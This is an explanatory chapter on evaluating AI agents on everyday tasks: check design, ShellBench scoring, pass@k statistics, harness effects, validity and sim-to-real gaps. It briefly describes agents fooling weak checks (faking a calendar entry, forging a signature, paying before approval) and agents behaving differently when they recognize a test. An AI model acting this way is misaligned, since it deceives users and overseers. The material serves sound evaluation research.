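The pharmacy example needs checks on the result, the permission note, the courier payment and the agent's report. Each check has a weaker version that is easier to write but can let a bad run pass.

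| Check | Weak version | What fools the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's internal record shows that a relative collected the medicine before 4 p.m. on Thursday | The calendar contains a pickup before 4 p.m. | The agent adds the entry and never tells the brother |
| The father's own account signed the permission note | The note contains the father's name | The agent types his name at the bottom |
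| Prohibited: the agent pays a courier before the woman approves | At the end, her approval is in the messages | The agent pays at noon and she approves at 1 p.m. |
| After the pickup, the agent tells the woman that a relative has the medicine | A message to her contains "picked up" | "The prescription hasn't been picked up yet" |

The check on the result works because it uses the pharmacy's internal record, which the agent can't edit, rather than the calendar, where the agent can write anything. The payment check needs the times of the payment and the approval because without them the final records look the same whichever came first. The last check needs an LLM judge or a person because there are many ways to say that the brother has the medicine. The judge should also see the pharmacy's record, or it might accept a message about a pickup that never happened.

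The checks must also accept other good solutions. The first doesn't specify the brother, because a cousin with the right papers would do just as well. The third doesn't require a courier, because an agent that gets the papers to the brother on Wednesday doesn't need one. An agent that does nothing passes the third check and fails the other three.

The tester can first try the checks on a complete correct solution and on copies of it with one planted error each. In one copy the brother arrives at 4:05 p.m., in another the agent signs the note, in a third it pays an hour too early, and in a fourth it never reports back. The correct solution should pass all four checks, and so should a version in which the cousin goes. Each copy with an error should fail the check for that error.

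## Turning graded runs into a score

Applying the four checks to one run of the prescription errand gives a tester four pass-or-fail results. To combine thousands of these results into one published score, the tester has to decide how to combine the checks within a run, how to count repeated attempts, and which tasks, harnesses and settings to average over. *ShellBench*, published in November 2026, has enough runs to show how much each decision changes the score.

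### From ten million requests to 53,100 runs

Koc and colleagues started from 10,456,576 anonymized requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software clustered the requests by meaning. GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, judged 233 clusters coherent, and wrote a short scenario for each.

Developers turned these scenarios into tasks. A developer first built a workspace of realistic files and apps, which had to pass an automated check and review by two people. The same developer then wrote the task and its grading. An automated review, which included trial runs by two models, assessed whether the task was fair and suitably difficult, and two senior reviewers both had to accept it. Tasks rejected more than three times were permanently dropped.

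This process produced 100 tasks. They count equally in the score, no matter how common the requests behind them are. Ten have their own test programs, and an LLM judge grades the other 90 against 721 criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. The median request in these 90 tasks has 43 words, but the median workspace has 188 files, some of them outdated or irrelevant.

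Twelve models attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in each of five harnesses, except that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't run in the Hermes harness. That makes 531 attempts per task and 53,100 in total.

The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the twelve models under test. To check it, annotators graded 290 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts, and 278 received a usable human label. The judge agreed with 89.9% of these labels (a kappa of 0.75). The annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 passing verdicts but only 64 of its 80 failing verdicts.

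This comparison covered single criteria, but a task passes only if all its criteria pass, so small errors add up. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of met criteria, a flawless run on a task with eight criteria would fail with probability $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$. In a separate check, Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

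### One dinner and nine criteria

Under all-or-nothing grading, a run must pass every criterion, and one task shows how much this rule can matter. The user wants a restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening. The agent must write a short note that recommends one place, rules out the near-misses, and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call."

The workspace has 180 files, and most of the restaurants in them have a problem:

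- A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private party.
- Baan Thai's free table is at its more distant branch, and the nearer branch can't promise a meal without shellfish, to which one guest is allergic.
- Cicoria charges £38 a head, but service brings that to about £43, above the group's usual £35 to £38.
- Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 p.m. and noted the guests' allergies, and a voucher keeps the bill within the usual range.

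One of the nine criteria requires the note to name five sources: the group chat, the calendar entry for Zainab's journey, the record of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of the 531 attempts, but met all nine criteria in only 152. In another 331, they failed only the source criterion. The pass rate was 28.6%, and without that criterion it would have been 91%.

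The strict grade is reasonable because the user asked for the files, and anyone verifying the choice needs to know which of the 180 the agent relied on. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, calls the standard deliberately demanding, because one missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use.

But the 331 notes received the same grade as a note that would send four people to a closed restaurant. The request also didn't specify that five sources were decisive. In one published example, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five, and a user might well have accepted its note as complete. The criterion partly measures the harness. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only on the sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

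### Partial credit and its problems

The usual alternative is partial credit, which scores a run by the share of its checks that pass, often weighting some checks more than others. Each of the 331 notes would then score eight out of nine. But the note recommending Marlowe Bistro could also earn more than half the points, since it might still account for the allergies, stay within the budget and protect everyone's privacy.

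The pharmacy errand has the same problem if its four checks count equally. An agent that does nothing scores 25%, because it never pays a courier without approval. An agent that forges the father's signature but does everything else correctly scores 75%, the same as one whose only mistake is forgetting to report back.

All-or-nothing grading avoids these results but hides how close a failed run came to passing. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, runs graded zero still passed 52% to 66% of their checks on average. Partial credit raised weaker models' scores the most, so it also makes agents look more alike.

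Koc and colleagues tested how much their strict grading affected the results by rescoring the same submissions with some criteria removed. Without the source criteria, which appear in 77 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Removing the criteria on outdated information as well raised it to 74.7%, and raised the pass rate of the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, from 18.8% to 38.4%. Relying on an outdated record is a real mistake, so the higher figures aren't necessarily fairer. Only two pairs of neighboring models swapped places in the ranking, but Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses. The broad ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the claim that agents fail four in ten everyday tasks.

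Some benchmarks combine the two methods. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 77 everyday tasks on the live web and scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. A run passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Across 23 configurations, 32.3% of runs passed. Even among four high-scoring configurations, 57% of the parts scored below 5, but most of those scored 4, so requiring full marks would have failed many runs for small flaws. The pass rate still depends on the choice of 85% as the threshold.

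*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, reports both the average score with partial credit and the share of complete passes, which lets readers see when a lead depends on the scoring rule. On its multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus had the highest observed share of complete passes whether GPT Sol or Opus itself was the judge. The lead in partial credit moved from Opus to Gemini when the judge changed, but by a margin of only 0.005.

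For the pharmacy errand, the tester could require that the medicine was collected, the signature was genuine and the payment was approved. A run that fails any of these checks would score zero. A run that passes all three but doesn't report back to the woman would earn partial credit, because her father has his medicine even if she is still worried.

A combined score can also hide safety problems. Of the 26,151 *ShellBench* attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth on pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

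The safety figures also need care because they partly measure completeness. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails. In 711 runs, the agent left no files and failed every criterion of its task. Excluding such runs lowers Gemini's safety failure rate to 15.8%.

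### Success once, or every time

Agents may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers usually run each task several times. Three measures summarize the results. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of passing task $i$ in one attempt, and $M$ the number of tasks. If attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i^k.$$

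Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all $k$. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k.

The tester doesn't know $p_i$, only that the agent passed $C$ of $N$ attempts at the task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the standard estimates for one task:

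$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $N$. Suppose an agent passes three of five attempts. Any three attempts include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.1. Cubing the observed pass rate would give $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The tester has to make these estimates for each task and then average them, because applying the formulas to the overall pass rate gives a different answer.

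GPT-6 Astra shows how large the difference can be. Averaged over the five harnesses, its pass@1 was 62.5%, its pass@3 75.1% and its pass^3 48.8%. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, pass@3 would be $1 - 0.375^3 = 94.7\%$ and pass^3 would be $0.625^3 = 24.4\%$. The three published figures also determine how often the agent passed a task exactly once or twice:

| Successes in three attempts | If every task had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra |
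|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra passed nearly half the tasks on every run, failed a quarter on every run, and had mixed results on about 26%. If all tasks were equally hard, about 70% would have had mixed results, so Astra's failures are concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly by chance.

The same figures imply that after one failure, a second attempt at the same task would succeed only about 23% of the time, not 62.5%. After one success, the next attempt would succeed about 86% of the time. A developer would learn more from studying the tasks that always fail than from adding automatic retries. Some of the mixed results may also come from the judge, which, as Koc notes, graded each run only once.

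Astra's scores of 75% and 49% describe the same three attempts, so the lower score doesn't mean that Astra got worse. These measures are easy to misread, and *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly reports that Astra was 75% accurate in one test and fell to 49% when the test was repeated two more times.

The relevant measure depends on the task. Pass@k suits a task where the user can recognize a bad result and easily try again, such as drafting an invitation. It is a poor measure for payments, because the user can't always undo a wrong one. Pass^k is better for a task that has to go right every week.

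The gap between the two measures can become large with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

The top three pass rates on *ShellBench* are 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra), 61.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 61.4% (GPT-6.1 Sol). First and third place differ by 1.1 points, or about one task in a hundred, so a different selection of 100 tasks could easily have reversed the order.

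If an agent tries each of 100 tasks once, the standard error of a 62.5% pass rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{100}} \approx 4.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over all tasks of that kind. Repeating each task reduces it, but not by much. Milletarì and Kundu split the squared error into two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right).$$

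Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks, $q$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and measures how much results vary by luck between attempts at the same task, and $N$ is the number of attempts per task. Astra's three pass rates imply a $\tau^2$ of about 0.147 and a $q$ of about 0.088. The standard error is 4.8 points with one attempt per task, 4.2 with three and 3.8 with infinitely many. Halving the 3.8 points would take 400 tasks.

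The error matters only if the score is meant to apply beyond the test. More attempts can show as precisely as the tester likes which model did better on these 100 tasks, but few users care about specific tasks such as Zainab's dinner for their own sake. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and more attempts can't correct for a poor selection.

Published error figures often cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. In the full results, Koc and colleagues print a "±" next to each pass rate, such as 64.7 ± 2.5 for Astra in Codex. The ± figure is the variation between three attempts and leaves out the error from the choice of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports both sources of error separately and adds paired tests for comparing models.

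When two models have tried the same tasks, a paired comparison takes the difference between their results on each task and averages the differences. Suppose the models get the same result on 90 of 100 tasks and the first wins the other ten, for a lead of ten points. If we treated their results as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks, the lead would have a standard error of about seven points and might be luck. The paired comparison reduces the standard error to three points and makes the lead clear, because the 90 shared results cancel out.

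Testers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and compute the difference between the models on that draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) does this with the same draw for every condition, which keeps the comparison paired.

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 game-development tasks. Paired comparisons cut the smallest difference the test could reliably detect between a typical pair of models from 18.3 points to 9.2. The top five models finished within 1.1 points of one another, as the top three did on *ShellBench*.

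Those five models succeeded on different tasks, however. Only 27 tasks were solved in most attempts by all five, but 58 were solved by at least one. The average scores of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by only 0.1 points, but their results differed clearly on 17 tasks, with one model doing better on eight and the other on nine. Models with nearly equal averages may therefore perform differently for someone who needs one kind of task.

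Koc and colleagues published paired intervals for the safety results but not for pass rates. The 11-point gap in safety failures between Gemini and Astra has an interval from 6.4 to 16.1 points, or about five points either way. If the pass rates are similarly uncertain, we can't tell from the benchmark which of the top three models is best.

### Harness, effort and cost

Pass rates averaged over the eleven models that ran in every harness ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, but OpenClaw led the next harness, Pi, by only 0.01 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Koc and colleagues calculated that the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. The rest came from particular combinations of model and harness and from chance.

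Some combinations of model and harness affect the score a great deal. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code, nine points below its average, partly because it left no files in 18.9% of its runs there. That suggests a poor fit between model and harness more than a lack of ability. Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model. They limit this claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

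The two results are more consistent than they seem. The eleven models include some very weak ones, which makes the choice of model look decisive. Among the top five, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the harness's share rises to 16.5%. Applying the same calculation to the published scores of the top three gives about 2% for the model and 55% for the harness. The model's share is bound to be small when three models are nearly tied, but someone who has already narrowed the list to the best models faces the same choice. For that person, the harness deserves more attention than small differences in leaderboard scores.

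Huang and colleagues also found large gaps between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of their tasks in Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. But the model ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and medium in Qwen Code, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

Effort level also changes the ranking. On *ShellBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest effort to 48.9% at its highest, while the top three models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. Sonnet ranks ninth when the score averages all three effort levels and sixth when every model uses its highest. Users normally pick one setting, so the average doesn't reflect the performance any particular user would see.

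The top three differ far more in cost than in ability:

| Model | Pass@1 | Estimated cost per attempt | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |

The last column shows the cost divided by the pass rate. *SkillBuffBench* also reports this measure because it includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of each success. At these rates, 100 attempts with Astra cost about $91 more than with Sol and produce about one extra pass. The estimates use list prices and exclude grading. They also exclude what a failure costs the user, which could be far more than a dollar if the agent pays the wrong bill.

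The harness affects cost even when it barely changes the pass rate. An attempt with Astra cost $1.94 in OpenClaw and $0.60 in Pi, where its pass rate was slightly higher.

### What a published score should state

A score is hard to interpret without these details, and many publications omit some of them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent benchmarks it audited reported the cost of running the models, and none fully documented its harness. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that even a proposed standard form for describing harnesses omits the version, the date of the experiments and the cost.

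A claim that one model beats another also needs the paired difference and its interval. For a single agent, here GPT-6 Astra in Codex, a complete statement could look like this:

| Detail | Example from ShellBench |
|---|---|
| Model and effort | GPT-6 Astra, average of low, medium and high |
| Harness and version | Codex 0.163.0 |
| Dates of the runs | 7 to 20 November 2026 |
| Tasks and attempts | 100 tasks, three attempts at each effort level |
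| Rule for a pass | Every criterion met, or the task's own tests passed |
| Judge | GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort, one verdict per run, 89.9% agreement with people on sampled criteria |
| Single attempts passed | 64.7% |
| Tasks passed three times out of three | 54.7% |
| Standard error from the choice of tasks | At most about 4.8 points |
| Variation between repeats | 2.5 points |
| Runs that failed a safety criterion | 9.7% |
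| Estimated cost per attempt | $0.83 at list prices of 18 November 2026, without grading |

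## Judging whether a score shows everyday competence

GPT-6 Astra's 64.7% on *ShellBench* describes how one model did, in one harness, on 100 tasks that developers had built. Someone choosing an assistant wants to know whether it can look after their bills, bookings and family errands. To get from the score to that conclusion, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. The tasks represent daily life.
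2. The simulated world behaves like the real one in the ways that matter.
3. The checks reward what users value.
4. The agent behaves as it would outside a test.
5. Success in the simulation carries over to real affairs.

Whether a score shows everyday competence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, ecological validity if it resembles real settings, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance.

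Many benchmark papers barely discuss any of this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review ends in 2024, before most simulated-life benchmarks existed, but its questions apply directly to them.

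### Do the tasks represent daily life?

No study seems to map simulated-life benchmarks onto the full range of household affairs. The closest one covers paid work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of this work on computers. AppWorld, the simulated phone, touched 30.4% of the job families and 36.6% of the skills.

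Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders favor work that is easy to describe and easy to check. Their figures don't carry over to unpaid household work, which a database of occupations leaves out, but builders have the same incentive there. Paying a restaurant bill is easy to grade because it changes a row in a database, but no benchmark builder has an easy way to grade persuading a reluctant father to see a doctor.

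A survey like the one behind LifeVal lets the public choose the topics, but it doesn't settle how hard each task should be. "Finding childcare" can mean picking three candidates from a folder of résumés or spending six weeks calling nurseries with waiting lists. People who say they would pay for help may well be thinking of the calls.

Even a representative set of tasks gives an average over many lives, and no user has the average life. If an agent succeeds on a share $s_k$ of tasks of type $k$, and those tasks make up a share $w_k$ of a person's needs, the rate that matters to that person is

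$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

*EverydayBench*, the set of 77 tasks on the live web, reports results by type. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 48% of the comparison tasks and 69% of those that called for a custom document or tool. GPT-6 Astra passed 36% and 77%. For someone whose requests are 70% comparisons and 30% documents or tools, Opus scores higher, 54% to 48%. If the mix is 10% and 90%, Astra scores higher, 73% to 67%. But there are only 13 document or tool tasks, and Astra passed just one more of them than Opus. A benchmark needs many more tasks of each type before users can safely weight its results by their own mix of requests.

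### Mock apps and live websites

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) borrows a scheme from robotics and divides the difference between a simulation and reality into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world changes, and what earns a reward. All four come up in the pharmacy example:

| Part | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The closing time is text on a simple page | It may be in a photo of a handwritten sign |
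| Action | Every tool call reaches the pharmacy's page | The site may block automated browsers |
| Change | The brother follows a script | He may get stuck in traffic, or his wife may go instead |
| Reward | The record says "collected" | The father needs the right medicine in the right dose |

Some of these differences make the simulation harder than real life, so a score can understate as well as overstate what an agent would achieve in real life. Real pharmacies seldom change their hours the day before an important pickup, but a test may contain several such traps. Real families also correct mistakes. A brother who finds the door locked may ring the bell, but a simulated brother can do so only if the builders thought of it.

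Some evidence suggests that clean simulations usually overstate agents' everyday competence. Li and colleagues warn that synthetic worlds are often simplified, and that agents can learn habits that work only there. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 437 tasks with noise left in or added, including tools the agent has to find for itself and requests with false details. In one task, the user is looking for an anime series and misremembers part of the plot. Requests in simulated-life tests often leave out details, but the details they include are usually true. GPT-5, now an old model, averaged 46.15% on *AgentGym2*, so the tasks were hard for it, but the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the noise.

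*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids an artificial world by setting 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. Participants listed sites they used regularly and proposed the tasks. For each task, an annotator went through the whole procedure and identified the final request to the site, such as the one that places an order. When the agent attempts the task, it searches, logs in and fills in forms as a user would, but a program saves the contents of the final request and blocks it. An LLM judge compares the agent's run with the annotator's, though the agent may take a different route.

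Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of eight models, 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 had 6.5%. On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed. These results are from April 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) contrasts the 33.3% with the 65% to 75% that leading models reach on tests with artificial sites and desktops. The tasks, graders and harnesses also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to live sites. A better-controlled experiment would give the same agents the same task on a real site and on a faithful copy.

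The reasons for failure on *ClawBench* also say different things about competence:

- **Blocked access.** Anti-bot systems stopped many agents. The user doesn't get dinner either way, but such a failure reveals little about the agent's planning.
- **Stopping before the final step.** Six of the eight models had many failures at the confirmation page, where they never submitted the request. With a user at hand, some of these failures might have cost one tap on "yes".
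- **Giving up early.** GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and averaged only 13 tool calls per task.
- **Getting stuck.** Failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 in successful runs, often because the agent kept retrying something that didn't work.

Live tests leave out some of reality too. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a code sent to a phone, a government identity check or a payment they couldn't intercept. *PersonaCUABench* dropped 12 live-web tasks because the sites blocked automated access or didn't load. Because *ClawBench* blocks the final request, it can't test how an agent handles later problems, such as a seller cancelling the order or a confirmation arriving with the wrong date. A live version of the pharmacy errand would end when the agent submitted a pickup form, long before Thursday.

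### Realism against repeatability

Because the web changes, *EverydayBench* (Huang et al.) uses fixed grading criteria instead of a fixed answer. In one task, the user wants to rent a studio apartment, and the agent recommends one to three properties. Any suitable apartments can pass, as there is no list of correct ones. Code recalculates the monthly costs and compares them with the user's limit. The grading system opens the listing pages that the agent cited and checks the rent and the move-in date. An LLM judge then scores the parts of the result, including how useful the recommendation is.

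Since the grader reads the pages at the time of grading, an answer can become wrong after the agent has finished. Huang and colleagues measured this by grading one fixed set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times:

| When they graded the outputs | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the start | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The outputs hadn't changed, but prices, review counts and availability had. The researchers also did new runs of three agents, 30 days apart, and graded the outputs right away. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents ranked in the same order. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the comparisons between two agents had the same result. A live test can therefore rank agents that are run and graded at about the same time, but it can't fairly compare a month-old output with a new one.

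Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed the most tasks, 54.55% each. They produced files and recommendations, so the score doesn't show whether they could have rented the apartment.

| | Simulated life, such as *VibeLifeBench* | *ClawBench* | *EverydayBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Mock services | Live websites | Live web pages |
| Agent's result | Changed records over weeks | A final request, which the tester blocks | Files with cited sources |
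| Can the tester restore the world? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the agent's actions have later effects? | Yes, if the builders included them | No, after the final request | No |
| Main doubt | Whether the world resembles a real one | Whether sites changed or blocked the agent | Whether pages changed before grading |

Testers have to trade realism against repeatability. If they control the world, they can restore it and change one thing at a time, but the world is invented. The live web has real obstacles, but testers can't keep it from changing or fully inspect it. Replicas of real websites fall in between, though they are repeatable only while somebody keeps them running. *PersonaCUABench* lost three tasks because the host of one replica was unreachable.

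Whether to test the pharmacy errand in a simulation or on a real pharmacy's site depends on what the tester wants to learn. Checking whether an agent rereads the closing time on Thursday morning requires a simulation, because the tester has to know when that time changed. If the tester wants to know whether the agent can get past the login page, they have to use a real site.

### Would the user accept the result?

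A check can work as intended and still reward the wrong thing. *EverydayBench* gives zero to any output that breaks the required file format. Six cheap configurations delivered no valid file in 7.1% of their runs, compared with 0.3% for four high-scoring ones. In one case, Qwen3.7-Plus left out a required field, an error that might break software reading the file but that a person might never notice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that formatting doesn't distort the measure of the main ability.

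Other criteria on the same benchmark are closer to what a user would care about. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and wants a quick look at the market. The request doesn't mention local law, but the plan fails if the area doesn't allow such rentals. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't check the rules. At least three people had to agree on the criteria for each task, including unstated ones such as checking the rental rules.

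Huang and colleagues also compared their judge with two annotators, who scored 72 parts of the results. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.63 and 0.64). Because the annotators used the same rubric as the judge, this agreement supports the judge's reading of the rubric but can't show that the rubric captures what a real requester wants. The researchers acknowledge this by limiting their claim to observable qualities of the work and excluding the user's own satisfaction.

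Checks on the end state have a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers on *τ-bench* and concluded that its automatic pass-or-fail grade doesn't capture the full range of outcomes or the quality of the conversation.

Grades from people who would otherwise have to do the work themselves would be better evidence. In the pharmacy example, the woman could read the agent's messages to her brother and say whether she would let it write to him again.

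### Agents that recognize a test

A simulated life contains clues that it is a test. For example, the mailbox may belong to a television character, or every second email may contradict a calendar entry. An agent that recognizes the test might be more careful than usual, or it might be less careful because it assumes the money isn't real.

It is difficult to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. For *Instrumental Choices* (2026), researchers searched 1,680 agent runs for phrases such as "this is a test". They read the replies and the unencrypted parts of the reasoning. Most matches for the broader terms didn't show recognition, since a task about simulated services naturally mentions simulation. The clear cases were mostly in reasoning summaries from Gemini Pro, which usually refused or completed the task safely in those runs. But the search could find only what a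 model wrote down, and nobody knows how many cases it missed. There seems to be no published recognition rate for a simulated-life benchmark.

Whether recognition changes conduct is a separate matter, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) | Mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved |
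| Aranguri and Bloom (2026) | Models that mentioned a test behaved more safely, and for Kimi K2.5 the awareness itself raised the refusal rate |
| Schoen and colleagues (2025) | Reasoning about being in a test reduced covert actions |

Knecht and colleagues compared runs with and without such remarks and also wrote part of the models' reasoning themselves, which makes it easier to separate cause from coincidence. The studies used different models and tests, so both kinds of result can be correct. Models trained on documents that describe how safety tests work can also score better on those tests without mentioning a test.

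*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another study, which found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If that also holds for everyday tasks, test recognition is more likely to distort an agent's score for asking before it pays than its score for finding the right restaurant. A tester can check for this effect by running two versions of the same errand, one in which the woman has a plausible name and an ordinary mailbox, and one in which an obvious clue reveals the test. If the agent pays the courier without approval more often in the plausible version, its safety score on the obvious version is too high.

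### Practice worlds and leaked tasks

High scores can also come from practice in similar worlds. Such practice is legitimate, and some of what an agent learns from it is useful elsewhere. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes a small model trained only in environments simulated by a language model. Its success rate on AndroidWorld, a separate test of phone tasks, rose from 0% to 9%, so it still failed most of the tasks.

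The larger gain on *Claw-Anything* came from practice on worlds made by the same pipeline that made the test. To tell general skill from familiarity with that pipeline, a tester needs worlds that somebody else built.

Choosing methods because they raise a benchmark score can fit a model to that benchmark, even when none of its tasks are in the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who keep improving their models against one benchmark end up with methods that suit it. According to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, OpenAI has trained its models for tasks with browsers, computers and connected apps, and has used LifeVal to guide improvements.

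Leaked test material is a more direct problem. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* collection offers its task definitions, grading criteria and complete recordings of model runs for download. These files let other researchers check the grades and study failures, but they could also end up in a model's training data. Using live sites offers some protection, because a memorized route stops working when a site changes its forms. A second set now offers 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. TIGER-Lab grades it in two stages, checking first whether the agent made the right kind of final request and then whether the request's contents met the user's instructions.

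LifeVal's secrecy makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the score. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing some tasks and withholding others. Testers can also write new variants of the published tasks. If an agent solves the published pharmacy errand but fails when the pharmacy closes at three and requires a different document, it has probably learned only that example.

### Does success carry over?

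No published study seems to have given the same agents both simulated errands and their real equivalents and then correlated the results. The closest is a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which 451 people replaced the simulated customer in *τ-bench*. It tests only one part of the simulation, because the shop and its database stayed artificial. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent that does well with a simulated user has shown only that it can handle that simulator.

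A comparison of a few leading models wouldn't settle the question. Suppose researchers tested 12 agents both ways and found a correlation of $r = 0.7$. The usual approximation transforms $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \approx 0.87,$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{12-3} \approx 0.33$. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.91. The simulation might predict real performance very well or hardly at all. Even a perfect correlation would establish only that better scores go with better real results. An agent could come first in both settings with 90% in one and 40% in the other.

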